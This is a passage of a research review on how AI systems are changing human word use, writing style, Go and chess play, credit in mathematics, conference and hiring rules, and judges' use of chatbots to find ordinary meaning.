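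To estimate how often people would have said a word without ChatGPT, they used a technique called synthetic control. Economists use it when, for example, one state passes a law and no other state is quite like it. They mix several other states into an artificial twin that matches the first one before the law, and see whether the two diverge afterwards. For the word "delve", it worked like this:

1. Yakura and colleagues had GPT models edit texts from before ChatGPT, and scored each word by how much more often the models used it than the human authors had. "Delve" had the highest score.
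2. They found 100 words that the models neither favoured nor avoided, and whose use in podcasts had followed a similar path to that of "delve" over the previous six years. They left out the words closest in meaning, such as possible substitutes, because people who start saying "delve" may say those less.
3. They mixed these words in whatever proportions best reproduced the path of "delve" before ChatGPT's release.
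4. They followed the mixture after the release. The gap between it and the real use of "delve" is the estimated effect of ChatGPT.
5. They repeated the procedure for each of the 100 other words, as if ChatGPT had favoured that word instead. In science and technology podcasts, none of them departed from its own mixture as sharply as "delve" did, which gives a p-value of about 0.01.

The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its estimated level without ChatGPT.

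| Podcasts | 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample of all categories | 9% above | 35% below |

The early rise was clearest in science and technology and weak in the general sample. In sports podcasts, "delve" was 7% below the estimate at that stage.

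Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts relative to their mixtures, 13 of them clearly so. Eight became less common, two of them clearly. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed more common. When Yakura and colleagues pretended that ChatGPT had come out on each of 28 earlier dates, the average effect on these words was close to zero, so they weren't already rising. People also don't need these words to talk about AI, as they do "prompt".

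This is the best evidence so far that AI has changed how people speak. The method assumes that ChatGPT didn't change how people use the comparison words, which nobody can check. The researchers also didn't know which speakers used chatbots. A host could have learned "meticulous" from ChatGPT, from an article written with it or from a guest. All of these would count as effects of AI, but the word would have spread differently in each case.

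A smaller study found more mixed results. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared word use before and after 2022 in 22 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology. Of 34 words that AI models are known to favour, 20 appeared in the podcasts. As a group, these 20 became significantly more common, while 87 synonyms showed no significant change. Individually, only five of the 20 rose significantly, and "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly.

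"Delve" rose by 47%, much as it did in the larger study, but the increase wasn't statistically significant because speakers used the word only about 30 times in the earlier period and 50 times in the later one. "Align" rose significantly, but many guests may have been discussing how to align AI with human values. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied about a fifth of the words from the earlier period and almost a third from the later one, so some of the changes may reflect who was talking. Anderson and colleagues had no estimate of what would have happened without AI. They say that some of the words were already becoming more common in writing, and that AI may have amplified this trend.

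### Picking up a chatbot's words

Yakura and colleagues also tested directly whether a chatbot can change someone's choice of words. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 496 people to play a picture game. In each of 12 rounds, a chatbot described one of six images, and the player had to pick it out and then describe it aloud. The chatbot had secret instructions to use one randomly chosen word from each of nine pairs of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup" or "fix" and "repair".

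During the game, players used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of arithmetic and puzzles, they described new images without the chatbot, using its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When they later had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

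The random draw means that the chatbot caused the difference, but it's less clear that players had adopted the words as their own. They gave their last descriptions for an imaginary partner in a future round of the same game, so they had reason to reuse words that had just worked. The smaller effect in the final choice, where 50% would mean no preference, may be a better measure of what they preferred. The experiment also lasted only one session, and "mug" is an everyday word without the associations of "delve".

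### The decline of "delve"

Writers can also start avoiding words associated with AI. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked word use in 1.29 million abstracts on the preprint site arXiv. In March and April 2024, several papers identified "delve", "intricate", "realm" and similar words as signs of ChatGPT. These words began to appear less often in new abstracts almost immediately. Use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising, but the word was already so common that few readers would find it suspicious.

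The bad reputation of "delve" probably started its decline, and newer models, which use the word less, helped it along. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta note that the decline began before that. Yakura and colleagues' figures support them. When GPT-3.5 edited abstracts, its odds of using "delve" were about 380 times those of the human authors. GPT-4o's odds were still about 40 times the human level, and only GPT-5's fell below it. Writers who pasted GPT-4o's text unedited would therefore have kept overusing the word.

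Anderson and colleagues report that "delve" fell from about 22 uses per million words in biomedical abstracts in 2024 to 15 in early 2025. Whether a word stays common also depends on the setting. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found that "underscore" had become the most prominent AI word in full biomedical papers, and suggests that authors find it more acceptable than "delve" or "showcase". In the podcasts, however, "underscore" declined while "showcase" kept its gains.

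The decline of "delve" looks more like the result of a social norm than its rise did. People may have picked up the word without noticing, but many seem to have dropped it because they expected readers to think less of them for using it. In Bicchieri's terms, that is a normative expectation, though nobody has surveyed authors to confirm it. The norm is against sounding like a machine, but people can only avoid the habits they recognize, so an author who deletes "delve" may leave ten instances of "significant" in place.

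### Variety between writers

Vocabulary can shift while writers remain as different from one another as before. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured those differences by scoring texts on complexity, including how varied the vocabulary is and how far apart grammatically connected words are. They then calculated the variance of the scores, which is lower when people write at similar levels of complexity. *Nature Human Behaviour* published a revised version, covering more than 880,000 texts, in August 2026.

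One part of the work tracks real writing over time. In the 2025 version, variance fell after ChatGPT's release in Reddit stories, local news articles and arXiv abstracts on computer vision and language technology. But the abstracts had been growing more alike since 2018, and the release was followed only by a faster rate of change. In local news, variance dropped abruptly at the release, which is surprisingly early if the cause was journalists gradually adopting ChatGPT.

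Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of AI text in earlier months predicted the variance in later months. It did at several time lags for the abstracts, but at none for the news. It did at one lag out of 20 for the Reddit stories, which is about what chance would produce. They measured the share with a detector called Binoculars. When Geng and Trotta ran the same detector on arXiv abstracts, its average score hardly changed over the years, or even after a model had revised the abstracts. The trends are compatible with an effect of AI, but they are weak evidence for one.

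In the other part, an experiment on the models, Sourati and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro to rephrase thousands of human texts or improve their grammar. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that this reduced the variance by 21% to 50%. Software that guesses an author's personal characteristics, such as age or personality, also became six percentage points less accurate. The 2025 version includes some exceptions. For example, GPT-3.5 did not change the variance of one large set of essays.

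This shows what could happen if everyone gave whole texts to a model, not how much variety English has already lost. When only some people use AI, variance could rise for a while because their polished texts would stand out. Juzek mentions a study of English-language news that found more AI-style vocabulary but no clear sign that the writing had become more uniform.

*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) compared papers in health informatics and found that AI-assisted ones covered a narrower range of topics and ideas, but drew on more diverse earlier work and represented more of the world. AI may not be the cause of these differences, because authors who use it may differ in many other ways from those who don't.

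### Does rewriting keep the meaning?

Sourati and colleagues concluded that the models changed the texts' style but largely kept their meaning. In 87% of cases, the original and the new version scored above 0.95 on an automatic measure of similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

A high score can hide small changes. In one of the paper's examples, a narrator tied to a chair describes the straps squeaking "when I tired fighting my way out". The writer probably meant "tried". Asked to fix the grammar, the model wrote that the narrator "tiredly fought against them", which keeps the scene but makes the narrator tired.

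*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that models significantly alter meaning even when asked only to correct grammar. It also reports that heavy use of AI led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question. An essay arguing for school uniforms and one that weighs both sides may get similar scores because they discuss the same things, but a reader would form a different view of what the author thinks. The two findings are therefore easier to reconcile than they look, since models tend to keep the topic and most of the facts but are less reliable at preserving the author's position.

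### Frequency and meaning

An essay's meaning can change without any change in what its words mean. A word can also become more common without changing its meaning. Suppose biologists start writing "meticulous" where they used to write "careful", so that "meticulous" becomes twice as common. If they apply it to the same experiments as before, and still not to the sloppy ones, its meaning hasn't changed. A word's meaning can also change without the word becoming more or less common. This would happen to "original" if teachers used the word as often as before but applied it to every essay that no software flagged.

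Nearly all the research on real texts and speech counts words or measures style. Juzek says that existing studies of AI-associated words examine how common the words are, not what they mean. Public discussion often makes stronger claims. For example, USC Dornsife quotes Sourati's warning that language models "subtly redefine what counts as credible speech". That may be true, but it doesn't follow from a fall in the variance of complexity.

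*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) comes closest to a study of meaning. It compares about 20,000 papers on language technology from before ChatGPT's release with 17,500 from after it. Software represented each word by the words that tend to appear around it, so words used in similar ways ended up close together. People are probably using a word in a narrower range of contexts if its nearest neighbours move closer to it, and in a broader range if they move away.

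"Ensure", which had appeared in many kinds of sentences, came to be used more narrowly, often for guaranteeing the quality of something, such as a set of annotations. "Utilize" became slightly broader. In the older papers, it more often meant using something to its fullest potential, while in the newer ones it more often just meant "use".

The shift was modest. Earlier papers supplied 60% of the sentences in the group that represents the older sense of "utilize", and still supplied 44% in the group that represents the newer sense. The link to AI is also indirect. Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 older passages, and many of the general words it added had also become more common in real papers. That ties AI to the rise in frequency, but they didn't check whether the model also used the words in the new contexts.

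There is also a simpler explanation. If a model replaces "use" with "utilize" wherever it can, "utilize" will appear more often in ordinary sentences, even though authors still understand the word as they did before. To test whether its meaning has changed, someone would have to ask researchers whether it still sounds right to say that a team "utilized" a pencil, and compare the answers of those who read many AI-assisted papers with the answers of those who don't.

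Peer reviews, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication, show the standards researchers apply as well as the words they use. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that 21% of the reviews at a recent leading AI conference were AI-generated. These reviews gave significantly less weight to a paper's clarity and importance than the other reviews did, and their scores were one point higher on average. Some of the difference may come from the reviewers themselves, since those who delegate to a chatbot may be more lenient or more hurried. The result also doesn't show that any human reviewer has come to care less about clarity. But an unclear paper accepted because of such a review has still met the conference's standard in practice, and the next year's authors may take it as a model.

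## Go, chess, mathematics and programming: what changed after AI outperformed people

Performance is easier to judge in Go, chess, mathematics and some kinds of programming than in essay writing, where two teachers can disagree for years about whether a chatbot's work is better than a student's. A game of Go has a winner, and a computer can check a proof line by line. AI systems now beat the best Go and chess players and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These fields therefore offer a natural test of whether superior performance changes people's standards and concepts. The effects have varied. Players learned from the machines, researchers rewrote their rules because of them, and a community of hobbyist programmers lost much of its reason to work together.

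### Professional Go after 2016

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. Professionals had been refining their ideas about good play for centuries when AlphaGo, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move with KataGo, an open-source program that plays better than any person. KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move played and after its own best move in the same position. The score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if KataGo's move gave a 55% chance of winning and the player's gave 52%, the player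 scored 97.

Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the database. A game that departed from known sequences at move 10 scored 50, and one that departed at move 20 scored 40.

The quality of professional Go play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before AI, the move that left a known sequence scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, these novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which reduced the gap to about 0.09.

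Some of this was imitation. *PGD* (2022), which describes a large collection of professional games, reports that players chose the AI's preferred moves much more often after 2016, mainly in the first 50 moves. But Shin and colleagues found that memorizing can't explain all the improvement. About 60% of the moves in their data differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games had already reached a new sequence by move 21. Players also replied better just after an opponent departed from the AI's line of play, when a memorized sequence would no longer have helped.

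Shin and colleagues can't compare these players with professionals who had no access to AI, because the programs became available to everyone at about the same time. AI is still by far the most likely cause, because the quality of play jumped after 66 years of little change. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty itself made the players better.

Go players made this change themselves by changing how they studied. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) explains that they used to learn by reviewing top players' tournament games and discussing them with one another. From October 2017, open-source programs let them look up how an AI would play in all sorts of positions. The rules of Go and the aim of winning stayed the same.

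It is less clear whether Go professionals' concepts changed. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) write in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that AlphaGo led professionals to reconsider which arrangements of stones are strong. But an arrangement's strength depends on how play continues from it, not on what players believe. A professional who stops calling an arrangement strong may simply have corrected a belief about it, without changing what "strong" means.

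### Did play become more alike?

Youngblood and colleagues define novelty as how far a work departs from earlier ones, and diversity as how much the works in a set differ from one another. If every professional replaced the old openings with the same new one, their games would at first be novel but not diverse.

Youngblood and colleagues report that professional Go players departed from standard openings more often after AlphaGo, but that the disruption was modest and short-lived by the standard of four centuries of recorded games. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s, well before AI could beat professionals, and then declined as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. A researcher who compared only 2015 with 2025 might attribute to AI a trend that was already decades old.

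Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found a similar problem of timing. They measured "strategic tension", roughly how much the fate of one part of the board depends on the others. They treated groups of stones and disputed areas as points in a network, and linked two points strongly if adding a stone at random tended to change KataGo's forecast for both. The tension is the network's largest eigenvalue, which is high when many strong links reinforce one another.

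Tension in professional Go games peaked in 2016–2019 and has stayed higher than it was before AlphaGo, so professionals now keep more of the board unsettled at once. But the rise began around 2008. Cerioli and colleagues note that this coincided with early programs such as Crazy Stone, which were still much weaker than professionals. Something else may have started the rise, and AlphaGo may have accelerated it.

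Evidence from chess points more clearly towards uniformity. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) grouped online players by how much AI feedback they had received. Groups that had received more feedback tended to play less varied openings (a correlation of −0.59). Keen players may both ask for more feedback and prefer certain openings, so the paper also compared the variety of openings just before and after changes to the website, some of which affected the feedback feature. In a small survey of chess experts reported in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened differences in style.

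All the experts in that survey also said that surprise remains crucial when people play each other. A chess player whose opponent has studied the line the computer recommends has a good reason to play something else. Teachers have no similar reason to avoid all writing the same comment on essays, such as "considers multiple perspectives", because no opponent gains from predicting it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

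DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it may have ideas that people lack. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such ideas inside the program and tried to teach them to people. They extracted the concepts roughly as follows:

1. They took positions in which AlphaZero had considered a strong line of play and a weaker one, and recorded the numbers inside its network for each line.
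2. They searched for a simple pattern, a vector *v*, that scored the strong lines at least as high as the weak ones. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's numbers for a strong and a weak line, then *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻. Each such pattern was a candidate concept.
3. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that strongly exhibited the pattern. If this didn't help it with other positions of the same kind, they discarded the concept as unteachable.
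4. They also discarded concepts that seemed to be present already in human games.

Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions before trying new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

The test had only four players and no comparison group, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the concepts. Practice with these unusual puzzles may have helped, or the later positions may have suited the players better. Because AlphaZero's choice counted as the right answer, players could also have improved by learning what kinds of moves it tends to choose. The test also doesn't show that they used the ideas in later tournaments or passed them on. In Liapis and Panagopoulos's terms, it is evidence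 that uptake is possible, but not evidence of persistence.

Still, the grandmasters had no names for these concepts and were learning the distinctions from examples. The change also depended on researchers, who chose the concepts, filtered them and arranged the lessons.

### Credit for a proof

Mathematicians have had less time to adjust. In 2026, OpenAI released a batch of AI-generated papers that included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch had thought in January that a proof was 10 to 20 years away.

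Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, says that most of the papers were hard to read, even for experts, but he expects people to produce clearer and more enlightening versions in time. He also points out that proof checkers such as Lean verify each step in the proof of a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement expresses the theorem mathematicians had in mind.

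If AI can produce proofs, mathematicians have to decide what to give people credit for. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications to discuss this and related questions. The center's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) observes that producing theorems has been the main measure of achievement for decades. It recommends giving less weight to being the first to prove a result, especially when AI tools can supply the argument with little effort. It also recommends giving mathematicians more credit for explaining proofs, posing new questions, maintaining shared libraries and other work that increases human understanding.

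This would change what counts as a contribution to mathematics, so it comes closer to conceptual change than anything that happened in Go. People, not an AI system, proposed it after AI made the old measure less informative. The recommendations don't bind any department, and they may soon be outdated. Gasarch mentions that a colleague asked Claude for a more readable version of the Unique Games proof and got one. If AI also becomes better than people at explaining proofs, rewarding clear explanations will run into the same problem.

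### New rules at a conference

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already changed its rules. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important open problems "without the need for the authors to understand the problem". For the 2027 conference, the committee adopted five main policies:

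| Policy | Main reasons |
|---|---|
| Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions | Reviewers need time to discuss each paper properly |
| Authors must give their names | Authors should stand behind their work |
| The organizers publish every submission | Authors are less likely to send unfinished drafts, and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality |
| An author must explain the paper in a video | Reviewers can see whether the authors understand it |
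| Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose how | AI can help with research, writing and checking |

Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, an author should present the work in a 20-to-30-minute video and may use AI to prepare the slides. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The committee could therefore reject a correct proof of an important result because no listed author can explain it.

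A difficult proof used to be good evidence that its author understood the problem, because hardly anyone could have written it otherwise. AI weakened that connection, so the committee asked authors for separate evidence of understanding. Authors had long been expected to understand their papers, but no earlier rule had made them demonstrate it.

The 99 members of the program committee debated and voted for the changes, and the conference's steering committee approved them. They call the policies experiments and plan to revise them. The limit of five papers may need revision first. The previous two conferences had about 800 submissions each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, perhaps many more without new policies. STOC's public list contains 1,665 submissions.

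Researchers can also challenge the rules openly. In *What is the points of AI-disclosure?* (2026), Gasarch asks why STOC collects information about AI use if reviewers won't hold it against a paper. Authors are already responsible for mistakes, he says, and referees should already look for them.

FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, has also changed its rules. It banned text generated by language models from its 2026 papers, but authors may now use it if they disclose it and take full responsibility (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, 2026). STOC and FAccT both exclude AI systems from authorship, which fits Fenoglio's view that only people can answer for what a model produces. The organizers of FOCS, like STOC a leading theory conference, are asking researchers how its 2027 edition should change. Rabani, Canetti and Servedio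 stress in *FOCS community survey* that the result won't be binding.

### Hiring people who understand their work

Universities face a similar problem when they hire. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) describes a statement by a group of theory faculty proposing that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. The group also proposes that committees test more thoroughly how well candidates understand those works, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

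Fortnow thinks these guidelines are reasonable for departments to follow, but he says many of the problems are older than AI. Researchers already published the smallest results a conference would accept, and hiring committees already counted papers. Papers in the field list authors alphabetically, so committees also struggled to tell who had done what. AI adds new difficulties. Once committees use disclosures to judge candidates, people will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly, and many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could test candidates' understanding, though he expects computer science departments to be uneasy about this.

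The limit of three papers isn't new either. Huiberts, in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, says many European institutions already judge researchers on a few papers the researchers choose themselves. The national evaluation of British universities and the main German and Dutch research funders follow this principle. AI may therefore be helping to spread an existing norm, which someone looking only at American departments could mistake for one that AI created.

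### The closure of decomp.dev

Hobbyists who decompile video games recreate a game's source code from the finished program. In the strictest form, *matching* decompilation, the new code has to produce exactly the same program as the original, so anyone can check how much is complete. A moderately large game used to take a group of volunteers years. The website decomp.dev displayed the percentage each project had completed, and contributors enjoyed watching it rise.

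On October 15, 2026, the site's administrator, who goes by Encounter, announced its closure. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, quotes Encounter's view that AI can speed up the work considerably if people guide it and review the code. But people were also taking unfinished projects and completing them with AI, while contributing little or nothing to the originals. Others rushed out barely working versions of games that volunteers were still decompiling. Encounter could no longer tell which projects people were leading, and said that the progress counter had become a "hollow numbers game". VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) also reports complaints about "bad actors" who abuse open-source projects.

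The closure was only partial. *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the site removed its public index and stopped accepting new projects, but still tracks existing ones on their own pages. Koebler describes a surge of decompilation projects on Reddit. More people than ever may be decompiling games, even if fewer of them work together. Most of the evidence about the community comes from one administrator, and other members may see it differently.

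Success still meant that the code matched the original. But a rising percentage had also shown how much effort people had put in, and with AI it no longer did. STOC faced much the same problem with proofs, but unlike decomp.dev, it had a large committee with the authority to demand other evidence of understanding. Mathematicians also have wealthy supporters, such as the Simons Foundation (2026), which has launched a $15 million effort to help them adapt to AI. Even with such support, a hobby may be harder to rescue, because some members were drawn to it by the difficulty.

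The community broke up without anyone deciding that it should, although Encounter did decide to close the index. Many people with AI subscriptions each did what suited them, and together they made the shared project less worthwhile. This is a small example of the kind of loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear separate choices could produce.

### Why morals, law and politics may be different

In IVY's *How to Define the Enduring Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier distinguishes decisions based on facts from decisions based on judgement. If an AI system diagnosed cancer more accurately than a doctor, he says, patients would want the AI. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, but he considers questions about justice inherently human.

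Go is close to the factual end. Both players want to win and agree on what winning is, so a professional who doubts a program's advice can try it and see what happens. The mother who asks a chatbot whether her daughter's exclusion counts as bullying has no such test, so she has less reason to trust the chatbot than a Go player has to trust KataGo. If she trusts it and it is wrong, she may never find out. The experiment in which ChatGPT's moral advice influenced people even when it came without reasons suggests that some people will defer anyway.

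In law and politics, it also matters who makes the decision. A chess move is equally good whether a child or a computer finds it, but a tax isn't law without parliament's approval, however sensible it is. Citizens also disagree about what a tax should achieve, and a system's skill at reaching a goal doesn't settle which goal they should have.

People can also respond to a capable machine by redefining the activity. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a study that followed 16 philosophers for three years. As they came to recognize AI's formal competence, they drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have noticed something the models lacked, or they may have redrawn the boundary to exclude AI, and a study of 16 people can't settle which. Mathematicians are also redefining what they value, but they have to accept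 a correct proof as a proof, while philosophers can always say that a model's argument isn't philosophy.

Mathematicians do rely on judgement when they decide whom to hire, what to publish and who deserves credit. AI's superior performance forced a debate on those questions but didn't settle them. People argued and voted, and they can still change their minds. That is encouraging for other institutions, but STOC's committee had an obvious warning because it received a flood of new papers. If teachers' idea of a good essay shifted a little each year, no comparable event would prompt them to vote on the change.

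## Courts, schools and other institutions that use or resist AI

A court's decision about what a word means can bind people who disagree with it. If a judge decides that putting in a trampoline isn't "landscaping", an insurer may not have to pay for an injury, and later judges may have to follow the decision. American judges often read contracts and statutes by their *ordinary meaning*, the way ordinary speakers of English would understand the words. A few have begun to ask chatbots what that meaning is. Their published opinions record their questions, the chatbots' answers and whether the answers made any difference.

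### A trampoline and a robbery

James Snell installed an in-ground trampoline with a retaining wall and a decorative wooden cap. After a child was injured on it, Snell wanted his insurer to cover the claim under a policy for landscaping. The Eleventh Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, ruled on the dispute in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the ruling and wrote a separate opinion, called a concurrence, about how he had tried to work out what "landscaping" means.

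Newsom had started with dictionaries but found no single test for what counts as landscaping. Requiring it to be natural would exclude garden lights, and requiring it to improve the look of a place would exclude regrading a yard to keep water out of the basement, which Newsom had once done and considered landscaping. One of his clerks then asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. The answer covered practical as well as aesthetic changes to land, and gave paths, fences and water features as examples. Newsom found it sensible but worried that he liked it because it matched his own impression. They then asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping. ChatGPT answered that it can be, and Bard was less definite.

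None of this affected the result. Snell lost because he had stated in his insurance application that he didn't build recreational or playground equipment, and Alabama law made the application part of the policy.

Newsom still thought judges should consider using language models alongside dictionaries. The models learn from hundreds of billions of words, from novels to comment threads, and he expected them to predict fairly well how ordinary people use a word. A judge can also publish the exact questions he asked a model and the answers it gave, whereas judges rarely explain why they preferred one dictionary's definition to another's. A survey of the public might be better evidence, but courts lack the time and money to run one for every disputed word.

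He also warned that models make things up, that lawyers could try several until one gives the answer they want, and that people who write little online may count for less. When he asked ChatGPT about "toboggan", it described only a sled, but in the South and the Midland region of the United States the word can also mean a knitted cap. A court that relied on the chatbot could therefore misread a contract between two Southerners who both meant the cap.

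Newsom returned to the subject a few months later, when the Eleventh Circuit (2024) decided *United States v. Deleon*. Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier during a robbery but never touched him. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Dictionaries define each word but not the phrase, so Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what it meant. The 30 answers varied in length and examples, but all centred on bodily force or a physical device or barrier. The variation bothered him at first, but he came to see it as a strength, since people stopped in the street would also give slightly different answers with a common core.

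That comparison is weaker than it looks because thirty people would each bring a separate history of hearing and using the phrase, while ten answers from one model are random draws from the same learned probabilities. Repeating the question shows how consistent the model's answers are, but not how many speakers agree with them. Newsom called his test a "humble little mini-experiment" and presented the answers only as support for a reading he had reached by ordinary methods.

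### How an answer could harden into precedent

*Deleon* also shows how long a court's reading of a phrase can last. In 1994, a three-judge panel of the same court held that a robber physically restrains people if his gun keeps them from leaving, and another panel followed that decision in 2013. Two of the three judges in *Deleon*, Newsom and Rosenbaum, thought these decisions were wrong. They upheld the longer sentence anyway, because one panel can't overturn another, but both urged the full court to overturn the earlier decisions. At least five other federal appeals courts require something more physical than a pointed gun, so the same robbery could bring a longer recommended sentence in Alabama than in New York.

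No chatbot had any part in the 1994 decision, but a chatbot's definition could acquire the same force:

1. A judge asks a model what a phrase means and finds the answer convincing.
2. The panel adopts the definition in its *holding*, the part of a decision that binds later panels.
3. Later panels apply the definition, even if their judges think it is wrong or a newer model gives a different one.
4. Insurers and lawyers write new contracts with the definition in mind.

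In Searle's terms, the definition would count as law because a court adopted it. The model would never have any authority, and human judges would sign every decision. But those judges might still find the definition harder to discard than the 1994 judges' successors found theirs, if everyone they consulted had grown used to it by then.

Newsom's chatbot answers aren't binding, since they appear in a concurrence. But his published *Deleon* opinion reprints all 30 in an appendix, and developers train models on public text. A judge who asks a future model about "physically restrained" could get back an earlier model's answer, now attributed to a federal court.

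### What courts did next

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the majority of the D.C. Court of Appeals overturned the animal cruelty conviction of a woman who had left a dog in a car on a hot day, because the evidence did not prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Judge Deahl dissented, arguing that everyone knows a hot car is dangerous for a dog. Greenberg Traurig's *DC Court of Appeals Weighs In on Use of Large Language Models* reports that he asked ChatGPT whether, beyond a reasonable doubt, an hour and 20 minutes in 98-degree heat would create "a plain and strong likelihood" of harm, and received a lengthy yes. Judge Howard, who agreed with the majority, wrote separately about AI's risks of bias and unreliability and recommended caution.

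Deahl asked ChatGPT for more than the meaning of a word. His question included "beyond a reasonable doubt," the standard that a judge or jury must apply to the evidence, so he was close to asking for a verdict. The answer is also doubtful evidence of common knowledge, because a model trained on veterinary advice as well as dog owners' posts may give the right answer about hot cars even if most dog owners don't know it.

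In *Chaudhry v. Thorsen*, a defamation case from March 2026, a federal court in Illinois rejected an AI-generated definition of "groomer". The case concerned statements suggesting that a teacher was "grooming" a student. Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) recounts that the defendants cited a chatbot's answer to show that the word could have an innocent meaning, such as a man on his wedding day, a servant in a royal household or someone who looks after animals. The court replied that in context it could only mean someone who gains a person's trust to exploit or abuse them.

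The court added that this was not a proper use of AI to define a term "as envisioned by Judge Newsom". Liapis and Panagopoulos treat correction as one sign of a norm, and here a court corrected someone by a standard that began as one judge's non-binding suggestion. The correction appeared in a footnote that other courts are free to ignore. A norm seems to be forming, but it is a human one about how to consult chatbots. An AI-generated definition did not decide the outcome in any of these four cases. Judges who consult a chatbot privately leave no public record of it, so published opinions may understate how much influence the answers have.

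In a May 2026 article, also described in *Colorado Lawyer*, Newsom and his chief clerk, Alana Frederick, go further by separating the ordinary *meaning* of words from people's ordinary *understanding* of them. One of their examples is a teacher who carries a basket of live snails onto a train where the rules require tickets for animals. Snails are animals, but few passengers would expect to buy tickets for them. Frederick and Newsom think language models may help judges find out how people would understand such a rule. Judges would then be using a model as evidence of what people expect of one another, which is much closer to a social norm than a definition of "landscaping" is.

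### Do models give stable answers?

If a model captured ordinary meaning, small changes to the question shouldn't change its answer. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi tested this with five contract disputes that earlier researchers had used to show that models were reliable. They had tried 20 rewordings, and Choi generated 2,000 for each dispute. Several models' answers varied considerably with the wording. Brandon Waldon and co-authors showed with two disputes that someone could easily change a model's answer by subtly editing the question.

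Some of the same researchers ran another test that covers more cases and compares the models with people. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 138 short stories about insurance claims. In one, Steve's policy covers car accessories, and an accident damages his car's GPS navigation system. The model has to judge whether ordinary speakers would call the GPS an accessory, which would mean Steve is covered. The researchers asked about each story in nine ways. They reversed "yes or no", added "not", asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered two lettered options in either order.

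Across 15 models and 138 stories, the model reached the same judgment under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 model-story pairs. Three models were uselessly consistent on the plain yes-or-no question because they gave the same answer to all 138 stories.

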